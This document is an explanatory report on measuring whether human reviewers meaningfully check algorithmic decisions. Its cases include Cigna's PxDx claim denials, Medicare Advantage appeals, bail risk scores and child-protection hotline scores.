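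An average review time can hide a few proper reviews. If a doctor spends 0.2 seconds on each of 98 claims and 50 seconds on each of the other two, the average is about 1.2 seconds. The auditor should ask for the time spent on every claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

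Part of this disagreement is about what the review is supposed to involve. A doctor could confirm in a few seconds that a code is missing from a list, but would need much longer to read a patient's records and decide whether a test was necessary. State regulators told ProPublica that they expected company doctors to examine the records. The same review time could be adequate under one policy and far too short under the other, so an auditor has to establish what the policy requires before judging the times.

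A planning document also suggests that Cigna expected its doctors to rarely disagree with the list. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review. Before any doctor had seen the claims, officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed patients' claims against Cigna for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their health plans that entitled them to the money. But the judge let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that Cigna's policies stated that a "medical director" would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it could interpret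 the plans to allow PxDx, but the court considered that interpretation an abuse of discretion. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide how the doctors had actually reviewed claims.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) by the two sides. They proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the patients' brief asking to represent everyone with similar denials. The trial was then scheduled for November 30, 2027. A lawsuit can compel a company to produce its logs and its doctors to testify about them, though it is a slow and expensive way to measure a gap between policy and practice.

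### Appeals as a second measure

If a reviewer approves a wrongful denial, the patient may appeal and have the case reviewed again. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore an attractive but imperfect measure of how often the original decisions were wrong.

The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover about half of the people in Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for older people, and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures do not separate decisions that involved software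 from the rest.

Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115, and insurers overturned about 93 of those and upheld 22. The data don't show how the other 885 would have turned out on appeal. If people had appealed every denial, insurers would have overturned between 9.3% of them, if none of those 885 appeals succeeded, and 97.8%, if all of them did. The true figure is presumably well inside that range, but narrowing it would require more than the appeals data.

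People who appeal probably have stronger cases, or at least more determined doctors, and may need the treatment more urgently. As KFF points out, an appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The original reviewer may then have made the right decision with the information available. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill or confused to appeal. These biases work in different directions, so an auditor cannot simply adjust the success rate downward.

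The amount at stake matters too. PxDx mostly covered tests costing a few hundred dollars, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. If he had stopped after the internal appeal, Cigna would have recorded his case as a denial confirmed by a second doctor.

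More recent figures look lower but are not comparable. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The figure covers only non-urgent requests at six insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members rather than its number of appeals. If Kaiser Permanente's members still rarely appeal (they appealed 1.6% of denials in 2024), its 40% overturn rate counts for more in the average than its share of appeals would justify. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can weight the average by appeals using only the required figures.

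The best remedy is to have independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A few hundred cases would narrow the range of 9.3% to 97.8% far more than another year of appeals data would.

### What logs can establish

Logs are most useful for showing that a proper review could not have taken place. An auditor can time several quick, competent people on the steps that the policy requires and use the fastest time as the minimum for a proper review. If nobody at the welfare agency can open and read even the shortest file in under 20 seconds, and 700 of 1,000 logged reviews took less than that, then at most 300 were proper reviews. Some or all of those 300 may not have been proper either, since a caseworker can leave a file open while doing something else. The auditor also has to check that staff were not reading the files on paper or elsewhere before opening them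 on screen.

Logs can also show differences among reviewers if the software assigns them cases at random. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 randomly assigned denials, and one overrides 2% while the other overrides 8%. The standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If they had reviewed the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least about 6% of them. One of them would have been wrong in each of those cases, so at least one caseworker must have an error rate of about 3% or more. This minimum can be calculated without rechecking any files, although the log doesn't show which caseworker it applies to.

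Without random assignment, such comparisons can mislead. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) describes a federal report in which insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Some of that spread may reflect different patients or different rules about what needs approval. In KFF's figures for 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance both issued about 13 denials per 100 members, although UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times as high (12.8% of requests, against 4.2%). The rates differ because UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0. Override rates have the same weakness, because an agency that sends its caseworkers only the difficult cases should expect a higher override rate than one that sends them everything.

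Changes in the override rate over time are informative when the cases and the software stay the same. If the agency assigns cases in random order and caseworkers override 6% in the morning but 2% in the last hour of the day, they are probably getting tired or rushing. A fall from 6% to 2% over a year is harder to interpret, because the software may have improved, or the staff may have learned to trust it or stopped checking its recommendations. The agency could slip a few hundred of last year's cases back into the queue with the original recommendations. Any change in the override rate for those cases would have to come from the reviewers.

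## Bail judges and risk scores

An override log records where a reviewer and a system disagreed, but not what would have happened without the reviewer. Researchers have had unusually good opportunities to estimate that in American bail courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts the defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Courts record misconduct by the people they release, so researchers can check many of these decisions against an independent standard, which they couldn't do for the Polish job centers.

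### Four ways to decide

A court can combine a judge and an algorithm in different ways. The error counts in this table are invented:

| Arrangement | How the court decides | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The judge decides without a score | 300 |
| Algorithm alone | The recommendation takes effect automatically | 260 |
| Human with algorithm | The judge sees the recommendation, then decides | 290 |
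| Algorithm with human review | The recommendation takes effect unless the judge reverses it | 275 |

In this example, giving the judge advice prevents 10 wrong decisions (300 − 290), while adding a judge's review to the automatic system causes 15 (275 − 260). Both results could be true of the same court, because advice changes decisions the judge would have made alone, while review changes decisions the algorithm would have made alone.

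Most studies of courts estimate the effect of giving judges algorithmic advice, but a promise of human oversight usually means that people will review an algorithm's decisions. At the welfare agency, the right comparison is between the actual outcomes and what would have happened if every automated denial had gone out without review. Comparing caseworkers with and without the software would instead measure how the software affects their decisions.

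A person and an algorithm together don't always do better than either alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured all three, in which people with algorithms did best in only 16.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of those released miss court or get arrested again. The other 200 stay in jail, so if an algorithm would have released 100 of them, researchers cannot observe how those 100 would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

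Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record can make the algorithm look safer than it is. The judge may have jailed them for a reason that is not in the record, such as a remark about leaving the state.

Random assignment of cases to judges helps because some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose the algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. If a clerk assigns cases by rotation, every judge sees a similar mix of these low-score defendants:

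| | Share of low-score defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 80% | 14% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 16% |
| Straight line through both | 100% | 18% |

The last row estimates an 18% misconduct rate among released defendants if the court released all the low-score defendants, as the algorithm recommends. If a third judge also released 80% of all defendants but chose different ones, and 20% of them committed misconduct, that judge's choices would be 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm's. The 18% is an extrapolation, and it is more trustworthy when at least one judge releases nearly everyone in the low-score group.

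A second difficulty is that judges may have aims besides preventing misconduct. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem. It is worse for sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence, than for bail, where the law often limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an influential 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used differences in judges' leniency to compare an algorithm with judges. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In the study's simulations, the algorithm could have reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates assume that the algorithm decides alone, so they would not apply to a court where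 judges are free to disregard it.

### Kentucky before and after 2011

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

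A before-and-after study assumes that nothing else would have changed the outcome. If release without bail had also risen by 3 points in a similar state with no new law, a better estimate for Kentucky would be 10 points. This assumption is more plausible over a few months than over several years, when the mix of arrests, the judges and public opinion can all change. The initial jump is therefore a more reliable measure of the law's effect than the later decline is of how that effect faded.

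The timing of a measurement can greatly affect the result. An evaluator in 2011 would have reported a gain of 13 points, and one in 2016 a gain of less than 6.5. Staff could have calculated every required score throughout, so a check on whether they did might have found no change. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude from evidence from Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of risk assessment tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

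### Recommendations below a cutoff

A before-and-after study of a law also combines the effects of everything the law changed. Kentucky's rules made it possible to isolate the effect of one change, the recommendations given to judges. According to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), judges could already see risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received recommendations, but only in cases with scores below a cutoff.

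A researcher can compare cases just below such a cutoff with cases just above it, which is called a regression discontinuity design. The defendants should be nearly alike, but only those below the cutoff have a recommendation. Data from before June 2011 show whether the two groups differed anyway. With invented figures for the share of defendants who received lenient bail:

| | Just above the cutoff | Just below the cutoff | Difference |
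|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| After recommendations | 31% | 46% | 15 points |

The recommendation accounts for 11 points (15 − 4). Without it, 35% of the defendants just below the cutoff would have received lenient bail, so it raised their chances by about 31%.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The result applies only to those cases, and a recommendation might change little for a defendant whom nearly every judge would release.

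Better information cannot easily explain the effect, since judges had the scores already. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less costly to the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a similar idea. In their model, a judge without a recommendation releases a defendant if:

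risk of misconduct ≤ J ÷ (J + R)

J is how bad it is to jail someone who would have behaved, and R is how bad it is to release someone who then misbehaves. If J is 1 and R is 3, the judge releases anyone with a risk of 25% or less. If a recommendation to detain adds to the blame for a mistaken release and raises R to 4, the limit falls to 20%. If a recommendation to release deflects some of the blame and lowers R to 2, the limit rises to 33%.

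A judge may therefore study a case carefully, conclude that the defendant's risk is 22%, and still follow a recommendation to detain. The judge would have had enough time and information but, in practice, not enough authority. This would not show up in a log of the judge's reading time.

Judges also differed in how often they followed recommendations. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023), reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail rates between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. An auditor who checked only whether the scores treated the two groups alike would have missed this effect.

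### Do overrides beat the algorithm?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang come closer to measuring the effect of human review. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain and could override it. They asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had followed the algorithm's ranking of defendants instead.

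Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. A judge who releases 85% of defendants may see more misconduct than an algorithm set to release 75%, but this could reflect a preference for leniency rather than poor judgment. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants from differences among judges, who received cases almost at random.

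On average, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better, but the study covered only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so this group is about six people.

The better judges would have been hard to pick out from a log. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on paper. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

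The difference seems to have come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's financial resources. The others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which were not very predictive of misconduct. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

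These results depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods of extrapolation and different definitions of misconduct. But the court never used the algorithm without judges, and lawyers and police might have behaved differently if it had. The study can therefore compare which defendants judges and the algorithm would release, but it can't measure everything that automation would change.

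*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, describes another case of reactivity. Judges facing reelection became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterward. Closer scrutiny did not improve their decisions, since misconduct rates changed little.

### Sentencing in Virginia

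Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that judges' use of it varied widely, even though others had praised it as a national model. The judges they surveyed were also divided over using risk assessment at sentencing.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize a later study of Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations and that its influence declined over time. Age, employment and marital status predicted sentences more lenient than recommended. Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

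Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. A study of actual sentences would have missed most of these potential effects, because judges followed the tool only some of the time.

The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning some of them, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation predicts. Stevenson and Doleac's estimate of how the tool affected sentences does not depend on this assumption, because courts record every sentence.

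### Withholding the score at random

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided many of these problems by withholding the score from a judge in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomized trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions in real criminal cases. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

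Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not manipulate them. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

The judge could let the defendant go on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or require a cash deposit. These are not quite the same as release and jail, because some people pay the deposit and others stay in jail for unrelated reasons. The early results cover 1,891 people:

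| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, came to court | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show how to compare the judge's accuracy in the two groups despite the missing outcomes. They count a decision as wrong if someone on a signature bond misses court, or if the judge demands cash from someone who would have come to court without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error in a single case. But random assignment means that both groups should contain the same share of people who would have come to court on a signature bond. If fewer of them received one in the group with the score, more of them must have faced unnecessary bail. Therefore:

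change in error rate = change in share released who missed court − change in share released who came to court

Using the table's figures, this is 0.2 − (−0.6), so the judge's error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the score. That difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined estimate and found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

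They call their estimates relatively precise, but based on the raw counts, the 0.8-point difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The true effect could be anything from about 7 points fewer errors to 8 points more. The early results cover only around 40% of the cases in the trial, so the full data should narrow this range.

The more basic limitation is that one judge decided the cases in both groups. The trial is good evidence about how that judge responded to the score, but in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, some judges used an algorithm far better than others. A trial with 20 judges would show how much the effect varies between judges.

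A judge who sees the score in half of cases may learn from it and apply the lesson to the other half, which would make the two groups more alike. Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge's decisions depended on how many defendants had scores on the previous hearing date, and found no sign that they did. They calculated that the test could reliably detect only a large effect. It would also miss gradual learning over several months, which would affect both groups equally.

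### Why no change does not mean an empty review

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. They cite a combined analysis of 22 studies that found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. They call this a small reduction, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 30% to about 21%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect. They give more weight to the Dane County trial, where the overall rate of cash bail barely changed.

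It would be easy to infer that the Dane County judge ignored the score. The trial's own data suggest otherwise. This table divides the cases by what the formula recommended, whether or not the judge saw it:

| Recommendation | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
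| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

With the score, the judge demanded cash more often where the formula recommended it and less often where it did not, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. The judge's agreement with the recommendations rose by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), from 69.9% to 75.5%. The judge was therefore probably using the score, but the decisions did not become measurably more accurate.

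An unchanged total can have at least three explanations, which require different evidence:

| What the judge does | Agreement without the score | Agreement with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | Moderate | The same |
| Already agrees with the score | High | The same |
| Follows it toward leniency in some cases and severity in others | Moderate | Higher |

Agreement rates cannot distinguish a judge who considers the advice and rejects it from one who never reads it. Making that distinction in Pennsylvania required interviews. An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects on different judges, just as callback rates for men and women were equal overall even though some employers favored men and others favored women.

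These results concern the effect of giving the judge advice, but the effect of adding the judge to the algorithm looks very different in the same trial. Of the 948 people whose scores the judge saw, the formula recommended cash bail for 335, and the judge demanded it from 243. The judge departed from the recommendation in 232 cases, almost a quarter of the total, so adding this judge to a court that followed the formula automatically would have changed many decisions.

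It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements, because some outcomes are missing. In 162 of the 232 cases, the judge granted a signature bond against the recommendation, so the court could see what happened. In the other 70, the judge demanded cash when the formula did not, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

Suppose that 50 of the 162 missed court. Under the formula, cash would then have been demanded unnecessarily from the other 112. Even if all 70 of the people from whom only the judge demanded cash would have come to court without it, the formula would have led to 42 more unnecessary demands than the judge made. The difference in total errors is less certain, and could be anywhere from 8 fewer under the formula to 132 more, depending on how many of those 70 would have missed court.

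Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits of this kind from the real outcomes. They found that the formula alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, with or without the score. They found the same for Llama 3, a language model they asked to decide each case from the same facts, although newer models might do better.

The Dane County result may be compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, though the two seem to conflict. The formula there recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it, and the comparison did not hold the rate of cash bail fixed. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its cutoff is too strict. The judge may have been correcting the cutoff rather than the ranking, and a court could make the same correction by changing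 one number in the formula.

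## Child-protection hotlines: a software fault and a randomized trial

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, agency staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. A wrong decision may leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless, intrusive investigation. Some American counties give these staff a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from government records about the family.

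Researchers have found two ways to test how people use these scores. In Pennsylvania, a software fault showed hotline workers the wrong scores, which let researchers check whether the workers followed them. In Colorado, a county withheld the score for randomly chosen families, so researchers could compare what later happened to children in the two groups.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its tool in August 2016. For each child in a report, the tool estimates the risk that the child will enter foster care and the risk that somebody will report the child again. The hotline worker sees only the highest score. If any child's foster care score is 18 or more, the tool also flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

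The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. A family with six earlier reports might have appeared to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural test of whether people catch errors. An agency could not ethically run this test on purpose, because it would have to show staff false scores for real children.

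The researchers recalculated the correct score for each case, then compared cases where workers had seen similar scores. Suppose the tool shows a 12 for two families, but the second should have had an 18. A worker who simply follows the score will treat them alike, but one who checks the records or listens closely to the caller may notice that the second family is at higher risk.

The study covered 11,802 reports that workers were free to investigate or close. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported these decisions. The agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, and in 15% of the others.

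Workers also seemed to resist some false alarms. They sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged in error. Below the top of the scale, they were not clearly better at spotting overestimated scores.

### Many missing flags and few false ones

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) published a fuller analysis under the same title. Its counts show that the fault tested one kind of error much better than the other:

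| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score required a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not require a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags that workers should have seen. Workers still investigated the cases with hidden flags at about the same rate as correctly flagged ones. The earlier study found that this held even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

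There were only 41 false flags. If the earlier sample had a similar number, the 95% confidence interval for its 57% figure is roughly 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% for all flagged cases. The evidence is therefore weak that workers resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

The fuller analysis suggests that false flags influenced workers. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high in cases with a false flag as in similar cases with correct scores and no flag (p = 0.02, above the researchers' 1% threshold). Those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. This is compatible with workers overriding false flags more often than correct ones, since they could still have followed too many false flags.

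Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier study of this kind, about errors people in Maryland made when calculating the sentences that guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but became more lenient when recommendations for violent offenses were too low. The hotline workers were better at resisting errors that understated the risk.

### Measuring how much of an error people correct

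An auditor could summarize a test like this with a simple ratio:

share of error corrected = (A − B) ÷ (C − B)

- A is the investigation rate for high-risk cases that the tool wrongly showed as low-risk.
- B is the rate for cases it correctly showed as low-risk.
- C is the rate for cases it correctly showed as high-risk.

If A is 60%, B is 30% and C is 75%, reviewers corrected two-thirds of the error. A result of 0 means they followed the displayed score, and 1 means they decided as if they had seen the correct one.

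A reviewer who never looks at the score could also get a 1, so the auditor needs separate evidence that people use the tool. In Allegheny, the investigation rate rose from 65% before the tool to 77% afterward for cases whose correct score required a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% for other cases. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first part of 2016, before the tool arrived, so the tool probably influenced workers.

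The more serious problem is that the fault did not affect cases at random. A false zero changes nothing for a family that has no history, so underestimated cases probably involved families with longer records. Among cases with the same correct score, workers were also more likely to investigate those the software had underestimated. If workers had only corrected the error, the two rates would have been equal, so the underestimated cases were probably riskier in ways the correct score missed. The agency offered services or reopened an earlier case more often after investigating underestimated cases, which supports this explanation.

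The recalculated scores may also contain information that workers did not have. The researchers calculated them after some records had changed, for instance because the agency had identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations prompted some of these changes, a worker's decision to send a case for investigation could have raised its recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to affect scores much.

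Other organizations could use faults in the same way if they store what each reviewer saw. Allegheny's stored scores were essential because neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault. Planted errors would avoid the problem of a fault that affects some kinds of cases more than others.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies could not show whether workers' decisions made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) addressed this with a trial of 4,681 children in 2,832 reports, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022.

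Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on which families to investigate. They could consult a score that predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years, but only for a randomly chosen half of families. Families kept their original assignment if somebody reported them again. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

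Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to measure harm, starting 30 days after the first report. The main results were:

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits for injuries, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0 (average) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
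| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |

The 21% fall in injury visits is promising but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and other ways of combining them gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. They also had not planned the analysis of the worst 1% in advance.

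A coding error also overwrote some of the trial's random assignments, so the researchers excluded 238 children. Scores later became available for another 80 children who had been assigned to the group without them. Under the least favorable assumption about those 80, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.10). Evidence from a temporary outage was more reassuring. Children whose teams looked for a score but could not see it did about as well as those in the group without scores.

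### Better choices without closer agreement

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. An auditor who compared decisions with scores would probably have concluded that the teams ignored the tool. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge agreed with the recommendations more often after seeing the score.

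Later outcomes suggest that teams made better choices when they had the score. Among children they did not investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score (standard error 0.033). Among those they did investigate, the share found to have injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the rise probably reflects which children the teams chose.

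Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized a family's history and left teams freer to think about the new report. The teams' notes became somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" or "prior". The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, such as those with notes that expressed uncertainty.

Better choices about which children to investigate can explain the whole fall in harm only if investigations are quite effective. Because the groups were random, less harm among the 70% of children whom teams did not investigate implies that the other 30% would have suffered more without investigation, by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.06 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3). Yet the rounded figures imply that those 30% suffered slightly less harm than investigated children in the group without scores. The trial did not randomly assign investigations, so it cannot confirm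 that they prevented this much harm.

The findings on disparities are more tentative. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by roughly 55% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant, and the sample included only 170 Black children. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong evidence that disparities had changed, but that result came from an error in how the researchers used their statistical software.

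Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. The gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and the result was not statistically significant in the version of the analysis planned in advance.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there did respond to high scores. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell, whereas the Colorado trial found no clear change in later reports. Both trials suggest that scores can help, but apparently in different ways.

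### Bounding what the algorithm would have done alone

People made every decision in both the Allegheny studies and the Colorado trial, so neither directly measures what human review adds to an automatic system. The Colorado trial compares people with and without the algorithm's advice, only part of the four-way comparison in the bail research. The county could not have tested the algorithm alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score and does not allow a high score alone to justify one.

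Grimon and Mills instead calculated a best case for the algorithm, using children whose teams had no score. They assumed that it would investigate the 30% with the highest scores, the same share as the teams. This creates four groups, as in this invented example, which measures harm in hospital visits per child:

| Would investigate | Children | Actual visits | Best case for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
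| Team and algorithm | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Team only | 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Algorithm only | 200 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Where the team and the algorithm agree, the actual outcome applies to both. For the other two groups, the calculation needs assumptions:

- Children whom only the team would investigate do no worse without an investigation.
- Children whom only the algorithm would investigate benefit by a fixed amount, 0.2 visits in this example. The researchers tried a range of values and did not let harm fall below its minimum.

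These assumptions strongly favor the algorithm, because investigations help the children it chooses but make no difference to those whom only the team chooses. If the second group also lost a benefit of 0.2 visits, their average would rise to 0.6, the overall average would return to 0.34, and the algorithm would do no better than the team. The calculation would not be a best case if investigations harmed some children, because skipping those investigations would then improve outcomes.

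In the trial's data, teams that had the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than 1 standard deviation. That limit is generous, at about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically significant, so although the result suggests that this algorithm would not have done much better alone, it does not establish that it would have done worse.

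The researchers also considered a less drastic change, requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children. When teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 and were not investigated had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was 0.1. Such a rule might have helped teams without the tool, but would probably add little once they had it.

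Fogliato and colleagues made a simpler comparison in Allegheny. They estimated which cases the agency would have investigated if it had followed the displayed scores without changing the overall number:

| Investigation rate | Workers with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reports involving a Black child | 62% | 66% |
| Other reports | 53% | 51% |
| Reports from poorer neighborhoods | 58% | 65% |
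| Other reports | 57% | 54% |

Workers produced smaller gaps than the score would have. This doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate, because the groups may have differed in how many children needed help. The comparison also uses the faulty scores, so a repaired tool might have produced different gaps.

### Why these workers may be unusual

The hotline workers could often get information that the software lacked. In Allegheny they had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the tool displayed zeros. The Colorado tool did not use the new allegation. By contrast, participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had the same information as the model. If the welfare agency's caseworkers saw only a summary drawn from the same faulty database that the software used, they would have little chance of catching this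 kind of error, however carefully they read it.

The Allegheny tool also did not show which facts were behind its scores. A list of those facts might have helped workers notice the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

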